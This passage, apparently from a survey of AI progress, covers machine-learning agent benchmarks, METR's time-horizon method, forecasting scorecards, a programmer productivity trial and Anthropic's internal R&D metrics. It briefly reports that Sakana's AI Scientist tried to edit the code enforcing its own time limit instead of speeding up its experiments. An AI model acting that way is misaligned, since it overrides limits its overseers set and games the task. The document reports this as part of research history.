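| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 22.4% |
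| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 35.1% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% |
| March 2026 | AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.1% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 70.7% |

Better language models explain only part of the increase. Famou-Agent gained 16 percentage points in under three months with the same model, so the improvement probably came from the surrounding software. The agents also ran on different hardware, and some had only 12 hours. The table therefore doesn't show how much the language models themselves improved at machine-learning engineering.

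AIBuildAI made its largest gains on harder competitions. OpenAI sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. In the middle group, which takes two to ten hours, AIBuildAI won medals 61% of the time, up from 8% for AIDE with o1-preview.

Pro² Agent scored 70.7% when given 24 hours, the same as AIBuildAI-2, a successor to AIBuildAI. With 48 hours, it scored 76.0%. Its developers did only one run at each time limit, and did it themselves, whereas OpenAI recommends at least three runs. The two scores differ by four medals out of 75 competitions, which is weak evidence that the extra day helped.

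A system called Disarray scored higher still on the leaderboard, with 77.8% in February 2026, but OpenAI flags the entry for using leaked test labels. OpenAI lists four competitions in which files available to the agent give away answers. In one, a field in the data reveals the outcome the agent is supposed to predict. Those four competitions can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score, so they can't explain all of Disarray's 16.5-point lead over the best unflagged entry, which scored 61.3%. There may be other leaks that nobody has listed yet.

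Medals are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that in one competition, which involves recognising cacti in aerial photographs, an agent scoring 0.99996 out of 1 gets no medal because 150 human teams had a perfect score. In the paper's experiments on 17 competitions, agents won 31 gold medals, 17 of them in the cactus competition. One agent won gold twice as often as another but ranked lower on average against the human competitors.

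Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they say it matches "the capability of highly experienced AI engineers", because Kaggle's organisers have already done much of an engineer's job by choosing the problem, cleaning the data and deciding how to measure success. But with those decisions made, the share of competitions in which agents won a medal rose in two years from one-sixth to more than two-thirds.

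### Could the agents have remembered the answers?

People who win Kaggle competitions often publish their solutions, and a language model may have trained on them. To check for this, Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's page and most popular discussions, using the probability it assigned to each word. They found no correlation between familiarity and performance. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. Finally, they used a program to compare code and found no medal-winning submission that closely resembled a published solution.

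This is good evidence that GPT-4o didn't recite solutions. It's weaker evidence that memory played no role, because a model can recognise a problem from the data and reuse a winner's general strategy without copying code. In MLAgentBench, agents did best on old, popular datasets and mostly failed on recent ones, which gives some reason to suspect that memory helped. But the recent tasks were also harder, so the gap could be due to memory, difficulty or both.

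The tests of familiarity and of rewritten descriptions also covered only GPT-4o. The agents of 2026 use newer models, whose training data could include more discussion of the same 75 competitions. Some also search the web. AIBuildAI's designer does so before proposing models, and Pro² Agent does so to find suitable methods. MLE-bench forbids agents to view other people's solutions, but that rule is harder to enforce when an agent can search for methods that suit a well-known dataset. Competitions that began after a model was trained would be a much better test.

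### RE-Bench: agents against experts

In November 2024 METR, the former testing team of the Alignment Research Center, published RE-Bench, a benchmark that was closer to the work inside an AI company. It has seven tasks. In one, the agent has to speed up a language model's fine-tuning program without changing the result. Others involve repairing a damaged model, writing fast code for a GPU, or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) notes that MLE-bench compares agents with old leaderboards, while RE-Bench needs a reference solution for each task. METR scored the starting code 0 and the reference solution 1.

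METR also had 61 human experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting code in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The comparison with the best agents depended on the time available:

| Total time | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Agents scored four times as high as experts |
| 8 hours | Experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | Experts scored twice as high |

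Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, and they already knew a lot about the standard techniques. An expert might spend much of the first two hours reading the code and waiting for a first experiment. After that, the experts built on their results. Agents often got stuck on an early idea, so METR got better results by restarting them many times and keeping the best attempt. Restarting gives an agent more chances to find a quick improvement, but it doesn't help the agent find one that takes eight hours of accumulated work.

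Picking the best attempt was also easier than on MLE-bench, because most of the tasks let the agent check its own score. An AI company can often check its results this way when it is speeding up its training code, but it can't when it is deciding which research question to pursue.

The RE-Bench results thus suggested that an agent's ability to do a task depends heavily on the task's length. METR later added the RE-Bench tasks to the larger set it uses to measure time horizons, and in 2026 that was their main remaining use.

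### The AI Scientist

In August 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI presented a system meant to do research and write it up on its own. *The AI Scientist* (2024) has "fully automated" in its subtitle, and Sakana put the price at about $15 per paper. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) divides the original system's work into four stages: proposing an idea, writing and running the experiments, turning the results into figures, and writing the paper. People supplied working code for each research topic, and the system modified it. When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes tried to edit the code that set its time limit instead of making the experiment faster.

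*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the best-known outside test, criticizes the most positive reviewers for relying on Sakana's description without trying the system. In its own trial, coding errors ruined 42% of the experiments, and the system presented well-known techniques as new. Some of the generated papers had missing figures or leftover placeholder text. The evaluators still considered the system a big step forward, because it could produce a complete, if poor, paper for a few dollars and with a few hours of human work.

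Sakana's next version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), no longer needed people to supply code for each topic. It also explored a branching tree of experiments, much as AIDE does with scripts. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper, about a training method that had failed to help, received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it before publication, as agreed.

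According to the later peer-reviewed account of the system, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, about two of three average submissions would have been accepted. Sakana submitted three papers, which people had selected, and one was accepted. The system could sometimes write a paper that passes for a weak but acceptable human one, but this result doesn't show that it was as good as the workshop's usual authors.

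Sakana accepted part of this criticism. It reported that the papers contained citation errors and judged that none of the three met its standard for the main conference. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected it to be 19 years before an AI could do the research for a good machine-learning paper and write it. A workshop paper of this quality doesn't prove that forecast wrong, but it suggests that 19 years may be too long. By 2026 the AI Scientist was one of several such systems, and developers had begun to give agents research tasks in real projects.

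### Had scaling hit a wall?

While these tests appeared, people disagreed about whether progress in language models was about to stall. Since GPT-3, developers had improved the models largely by making them bigger and pre-training them on more data. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a long-standing advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pre-training had levelled off. OpenAI's Sam Altman posted that "there is no wall".

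Diminishing returns were to be expected from OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's loss, $L(C) = aC^b + c$. If $b$ were −0.05, for example, ten times as much computation would shrink the reducible part of the loss by only 11%. People disagreed about whether such small reductions would still bring useful new abilities, and whether developers had some other way to improve their models.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had shown another way with o1-preview, which it trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI found that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more computation per answer. o1-preview used the extra computation for one long line of reasoning, rather than to vote among many answers as Minerva had. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o needed six attempts to match the medal rate that o1-preview reached with one.

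The strongest evidence that AI progress had not stalled was OpenAI's o3, announced on 20 December 2024. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard, unpublished maths problems that Epoch AI had developed with more than 70 mathematicians and introduced the month before. The best earlier models had solved about 2%.

*Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts how it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions. Epoch AI had kept back only 50 problems for independent testing. The two organisations said they had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, but outsiders could not verify this. The publicly released o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI may have got its higher score by using a stronger version of the model or more computation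 per answer, and the two tests covered different sets of problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that by September 2025 no model had reached 25% in Epoch AI's own tests, with GPT-5 closest at 24.83%. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after that date aren't directly comparable.

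The 25% therefore overstated what people could do with o3 once they got access to it. But it was wrong to conclude in November 2024 that AI progress was ending. The 10% was still five times the best result from a few months earlier, and in September 2026 Epoch AI declared even FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated.

The sceptics had a better case about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Although it was very large and expensive to run, it did worse on competition mathematics than o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason.

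## 2025: measuring progress by task length, and scoring that year's forecasts

By early 2025, a model's size was a poor guide to its abilities, and many benchmarks could distinguish between the best models for only a few years before scores reached the top of the scale. Comparing GPT-2 with a model released six years later required a different measure. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed comparing models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person.

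### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues, nearly all of them at METR, worked as follows:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. The rest are the seven RE-Bench tasks, which count as eight hours each.
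2. They had skilled professionals do the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.
3. They ran each model as an agent about eight times per task and marked every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of task length.
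5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the same S shape as the one that turns reward scores into predicted preferences:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is 50%. Suppose an agent attempts equally many tasks of five lengths. All the numbers in this example are invented:

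| Time a person needs | Agent's success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 90% | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 45% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 24% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 9% |

With logarithms to base 2, the best fit is $\beta \approx 0.58$ and $h \approx 61$ minutes, so the agent's 50% time horizon is about an hour. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes.

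A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works, and the agent may finish or fail within minutes. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do everything that takes a person less than an hour. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord mentions simple spatial reasoning, which is quick for people and hard for AI. AI can also quickly do some work that would take a person extremely long.

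### The seven-month doubling

In the current version of the paper, GPT-2 has a time horizon of 2 seconds and o3 has one of 110 minutes, an increase of nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. A line fitted to all the frontier models gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Fitting only the 2024 models gives 143 days, but there were few of them. Measurements made in 2026 also gave a doubling time shorter than seven months.

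Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of its 31 attempts, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, much as AutoGPT did. OpenAI's o1 did this in 2 of 32. Its most common mistake was giving up too early, which it did in 16 attempts. However, the tasks o1 failed were harder than the ones GPT-4 failed.

The researchers extended the trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. That is 6.5 doublings from o3's horizon:

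$$\log_2\frac{167 \times 60}{110} \approx 6.5$$

Counting from o3's release in April 2025, a model would reach that task length around the end of 2028 if the length doubled every 207 days, or in late 2027 if it doubled every 143 days. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was later, in mid-2029, because they extended the long-run trend line, and o3 was above that line.

The trend can tolerate large errors in the individual horizons. If every horizon in the paper were ten times too long, the forecast would shift by less than two years, the time it takes for 3.3 doublings. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any model's horizon.

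### Clean tasks and 50% reliability

The most common objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. In those tasks, a program scores the result, no other people or agents interfere, and a single mistake is rarely fatal. Kwa and colleagues responded by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved about as fast on them as on the cleaner ones. This reply is reasonable but limited, because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically and were still much less messy than an ordinary job.

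METR also tried the method on a handful of real problems in its own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were about what would be expected from the contractors' times, but lower than expected from the maintainers' times. If the gap between contractors and maintainers is similar elsewhere, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a maintainer of the code 3 to 12 minutes.

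Another objection is that few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues therefore also calculated the 80% time horizon. It is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but has doubled almost exactly as fast, every 204 days. They had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon.

How far the horizon shrinks at high reliability depends on the shape of the curve, which matters a lot for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Ord considers a simple alternative, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work, so that its success rate has a half-life:

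$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Ord's formula is the continuous form of the earlier calculation for independent steps. It makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas METR measured between a sixth and a quarter. For the invented agent above, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of 53 seconds and METR's curve gives 15 seconds. The data can't yet show which estimate is more accurate.

The human measurements are uncertain too. METR counts only successful attempts, which probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because people failed at many of them more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the human professionals and got a horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid the professionals for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early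 and moving on.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same gain in ability. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth in horizons between 2 and 30 minutes may reflect the choice of tasks more than an increase in ability.

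The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. For software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, Redwood Research estimated in 2026 that the horizon was around 20 times as long as METR's figure. For typical work inside AI companies, it estimated a horizon two or three times shorter than METR's. A single model's horizons could therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60. Redwood Research had expected only a fourfold advantage on the easily checked tasks.

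### What 421 people expected of 2025

While METR was preparing its paper, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people answered, most of whom found the survey through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. Epoch AI, which published an analysis with AI Digest and Kokotajlo's group, describes the respondents as fairly junior and worried about AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected it in 2047. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

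| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real problems in Python software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
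| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did far better on benchmarks than Hypermind's forecasters had in 2021. They were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The OSWorld forecast was further off than the SWE-bench Verified one after the best known OSWorld score was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close before that correction.

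The medians may look more impressive than they are, because OpenAI announced o3 during the survey, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated the starting values only several weeks after the survey opened, so the results mix forecasts made with and without knowledge of o3. The RE-Bench result is also provisional, since it is based on one model's scores on five of the seven tasks.

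Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the low Cybench forecasts. Some forecasters relied on their impression that the benchmark was hard instead of extrapolating from past scores. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the score stopped at 81%. Epoch AI could not fully explain the gap and thought it might just be chance. It advises the forecasters as a group not to change their views much, because they had sensible reasons for expecting a high score, including that companies optimise their models for this benchmark. All the models Epoch AI had tested, taken together, had solved 87% of the problems at least once, so the median forecast required a single model to do slightly better than all of them combined. Epoch AI's advice applies only to this benchmark, and it took the revenue result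 much more seriously.

Part of the revenue miss came from an outdated starting value. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have raised the December total to about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year, to $30.4 billion. The forecasters expected faster AI progress than almost anyone but still underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

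The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier score is

$$\frac{0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.70^2}{3} \approx 0.26,$$

slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by. Most of the error came from weapons, where many forecasters doubted that a model could give real help to someone with only basic training.

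People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone who thinks high scores are a poor sign of useful work can expect scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is decades away.

### The trial with experienced programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR directly tested whether AI made experienced programmers more productive. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real jobs that needed doing, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each job to one of two groups. On 136 jobs the programmers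 could use any AI tools they liked, or none, and on the other 110 they could not use generative AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks that allowed AI were chosen at random, so the programmers could not save the easy ones for it. They also defined the tasks beforehand, so writing more code or splitting the work into smaller pieces would not count as a gain. METR asked experts to forecast the result and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy.

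| Source | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The programmers, forecast | 24% less |
| The programmers, estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The raw difference was 34%, but the jobs that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder by the programmers' own estimates, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

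To explain the slowdown, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. The AI also lacked their unwritten knowledge of how each project works.

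Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the programmers had used it before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. It is harder to rule out that enthusiastic AI users avoided the study because they didn't want to work without AI on half their tasks. Also, 16 people working on mature projects can't represent all programmers. Becker and colleagues say that AI may well speed up work on new or unfamiliar code.

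The slowdown is consistent with the time horizons. The jobs took these experts two hours on average. If contractors need 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own code, the same jobs would count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, far beyond o3's 110-minute horizon. An AI with that horizon would usually fail to finish such a job alone, and the programmer would have to find out where it went wrong.

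The trial's most lasting result may be that the programmers worked with the tools for months, were slower, and still believed they had been faster. Surveys that ask people how much AI helps them therefore need an independent check.

METR later had a chance to make such a check inside an AI company, when its staff examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. The results are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Employees with the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had answered informal polls with little thought and one person's speed-up doesn't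 carry over to the whole company.

METR instead looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks. Since October 2025 their scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and thought the true overall factor could be from 1.3 to 3. This estimate measures a company's progress, not how long a programmer takes to do a job, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 2025 trial. But it suggests that by late 2026 AI was substantially speeding up at least one kind of technical work.

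Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that the benchmarks cover work that is easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, the forecast that attracted the most attention in 2025, treated AI's contribution to AI research as the deciding factor. It came from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In co-author Scott Alexander's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents gradually improve in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research a lot, and the resulting systems reach superintelligence by early 2028.

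Its predictions for 2025 were more modest. Companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but few people would use them. Specialised coding agents would begin to change programming. They would work more like employees and sometimes save days, but they would be expensive and unreliable. By the end of the year, a fictional company called OpenBrain would have trained Agent-1, a model especially good at helping with AI research.

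The authors have said that these dates were earlier than their median forecasts, though close to what most of them considered the single most likely timing. They also didn't expect every detail to come true. Lifland, another co-author, recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story develop.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it estimated that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

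| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% at the time of writing, but the score rose only 2.5 points. By the end of the year it had reached 81%, still below the mid-year forecast. The AI Digest forecasters also overestimated progress on this benchmark.

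The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast one uses. Progress in the 80% horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error. Grading the graph is reasonable because the public had seen it, though the model is a better guide to what the authors believed.

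The AI Futures Project also gave itself a low grade, 17%, for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. After METR's trial, the project concluded that uplift had been smaller in early 2025 than it had thought. By late 2025, uplift was about the level the project had originally estimated for the start of the year. In a comment under the grading, the project says this arguably makes the grade too harsh, since the trial came out after the scenario. Replying to criticism on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors likewise said the score was so low mostly because they had changed their minds about the level of uplift, not about how fast it was growing.

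The authors averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. The simple mean of all 15 predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. The authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule but which they considered less central.

They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. They had been wrong about OpenBrain's lead, which was three to nine months in the story, but they estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. They had also expected no more incidents as bizarre as those of 2023 and 2024, and were unsure whether the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" counted as one. One reader gave the prediction about "frequently" updated models a B- to B, complaining that the authors had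 never defined "frequently".

The 65% is a self-assessment, since the authors wrote the predictions, chose the weights and decided the doubtful cases. They don't seem to have graded themselves generously, since other defensible choices would have raised the grade. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from that autumn, found that nearly everything the scenario had placed in August had happened by the end of September. That is about five months of predicted progress in six months, or over 80% of the predicted pace, but the check covers only the earliest and easiest predictions.

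The grade of 65% implies later dates for the rest of the scenario. In the original timeline, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, starting 21 months after publication and ending 33 months after. At 65% of that pace, it would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51 months, in mid-2029. The forecasters also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and expected the jump to start in mid-2028 and end in mid-2030.

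Since then they have reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. According to the forum version of the update, Lifland moved his date from early 2032 to mid-2030, and continuing at 65% of the scenario's pace would also produce an automated coder in 2028. The dates in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) were only slightly earlier. Some of the 2025 grades were also outdated by the time of the reply on Second Thoughts, whose author wrote that revenue was even further ahead and that valuations had roughly caught up.

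METR's report on Anthropic changed their forecasts much more. Five days after it appeared, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the update's central claim that if METR is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had put the chance of progress speeding up this much at only about 4%. Lifland moved his median date from about 2030 to 2027 for an AI that can do all parts of AI research better than people.

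The 65% for 2025 is compatible with being five months ahead in November 2026, because the two results measure different things. The February grade averages many measures over the scenario's first nine months, including benchmark scores and company valuations, while the new comparison covers a single quantity at a single company. The new comparison is also uncertain because it relies on METR's wide range. At a factor of 1.3, there would be little acceleration left to explain, and at a factor of 3, the scenario would look slow. Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

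## 2026: agents given machine-learning research to do

METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic does not show which parts of the research AI was doing. The easiest part to hand over to AI is the repetitive search for better training settings. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published autoresearch, a small program that has a coding agent do this search.

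### Autoresearch

The program consists mainly of three files. One is a 630-line script that defines and trains a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. Another prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent leaves it alone. In the last, a person tells the agent in plain English what to explore. A guide by Data Science Dojo describes the loop:

1. **Read.** The agent reads the instructions and the whole training script.
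2. **Change.** It decides what to try and edits the script.
3. **Train.** The script trains the model for five minutes.
4. **Score.** The agent reads the model's score on text held back from training.
5. **Keep or revert.** If the score improved, the edited script becomes the new starting point. If not, the agent restores the old one. Then it returns to step 2.

The fixed time makes the experiments comparable, as Garry's List points out. A larger network gets no extra minutes, so it wins only if it learns more in the same five. The score is the number of bits the model needs per byte of text:

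$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th piece of the text, and $B$ is the text's length in bytes. Lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into pieces of different sizes.

Karpathy let the agent run for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent did 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. (At five minutes each, 700 experiments would take 58 hours, so either the numbers are rounded or some runs ended early.) When Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a larger, though still fairly small, model, it trained 11% faster.

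The 11% is more informative than the 20. An agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps whatever scores better will keep some that improved the score only by chance, and those improvements wouldn't carry over to a different model.

Tobias Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, tried autoresearch on a model trained on company data. He reported that it ran 37 experiments overnight and improved performance by 19%. That figure isn't directly comparable with Karpathy's 11%, which refers only to training time. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the data are internal.

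Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that companies such as Google and Microsoft have used for years. In ordinary automated tuning, a person lists what may vary, such as the number of layers, and a program tries combinations at random or by "evolving" the better ones. Karpathy called one older method "totally useless by comparison" with an autoresearch agent, which can write any code, read research papers and use earlier results to choose the next experiment.

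The critics were right that the loop itself is old. AIDE had already combined it with a language model by 2024. AIDE keeps a branching tree of scripts, while autoresearch follows a single path. Because autoresearch accepts only immediate improvements, it can't make a change that worsens results at first but allows a larger gain later. Karpathy wants future versions to have many agents exploring in parallel.

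Commentators spoke of self-improvement, but Kahn notes that the agent was improving a different and much weaker model. A company could still use the same loop to train the model behind its next agent. Karpathy predicted that all the leading laboratories would do so, with swarms of agents tuning small models and then applying the best ideas to larger ones. He admitted that this would be much more complex than editing 630 lines, but called it "just engineering". He also said the method needs a measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, and a lot of research doesn't have one.

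### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports the results along with several other internal measures. The company added the last row of the table below in September.

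| Anthropic's measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed-up of the training code | About 3x (May 2025) | About 52x (April 2026) |
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1x (2024) | 8x (second quarter of 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

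All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic qualifies most of them. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code four times as fast, so a 52x speed-up is far beyond what people manage in a working day. But the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing models on the same code is more useful than the 52x figure alone.

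The 80% is the share of lines in Anthropic's production code that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. In a well-known forecast in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably applied the forecast to Anthropic alone and concluded that it probably had not come true. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic reported "over 80%" by the stricter production-code measure. Amodei was right about the direction but probably too early by at least several months, even for a company that sells coding agents.

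Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

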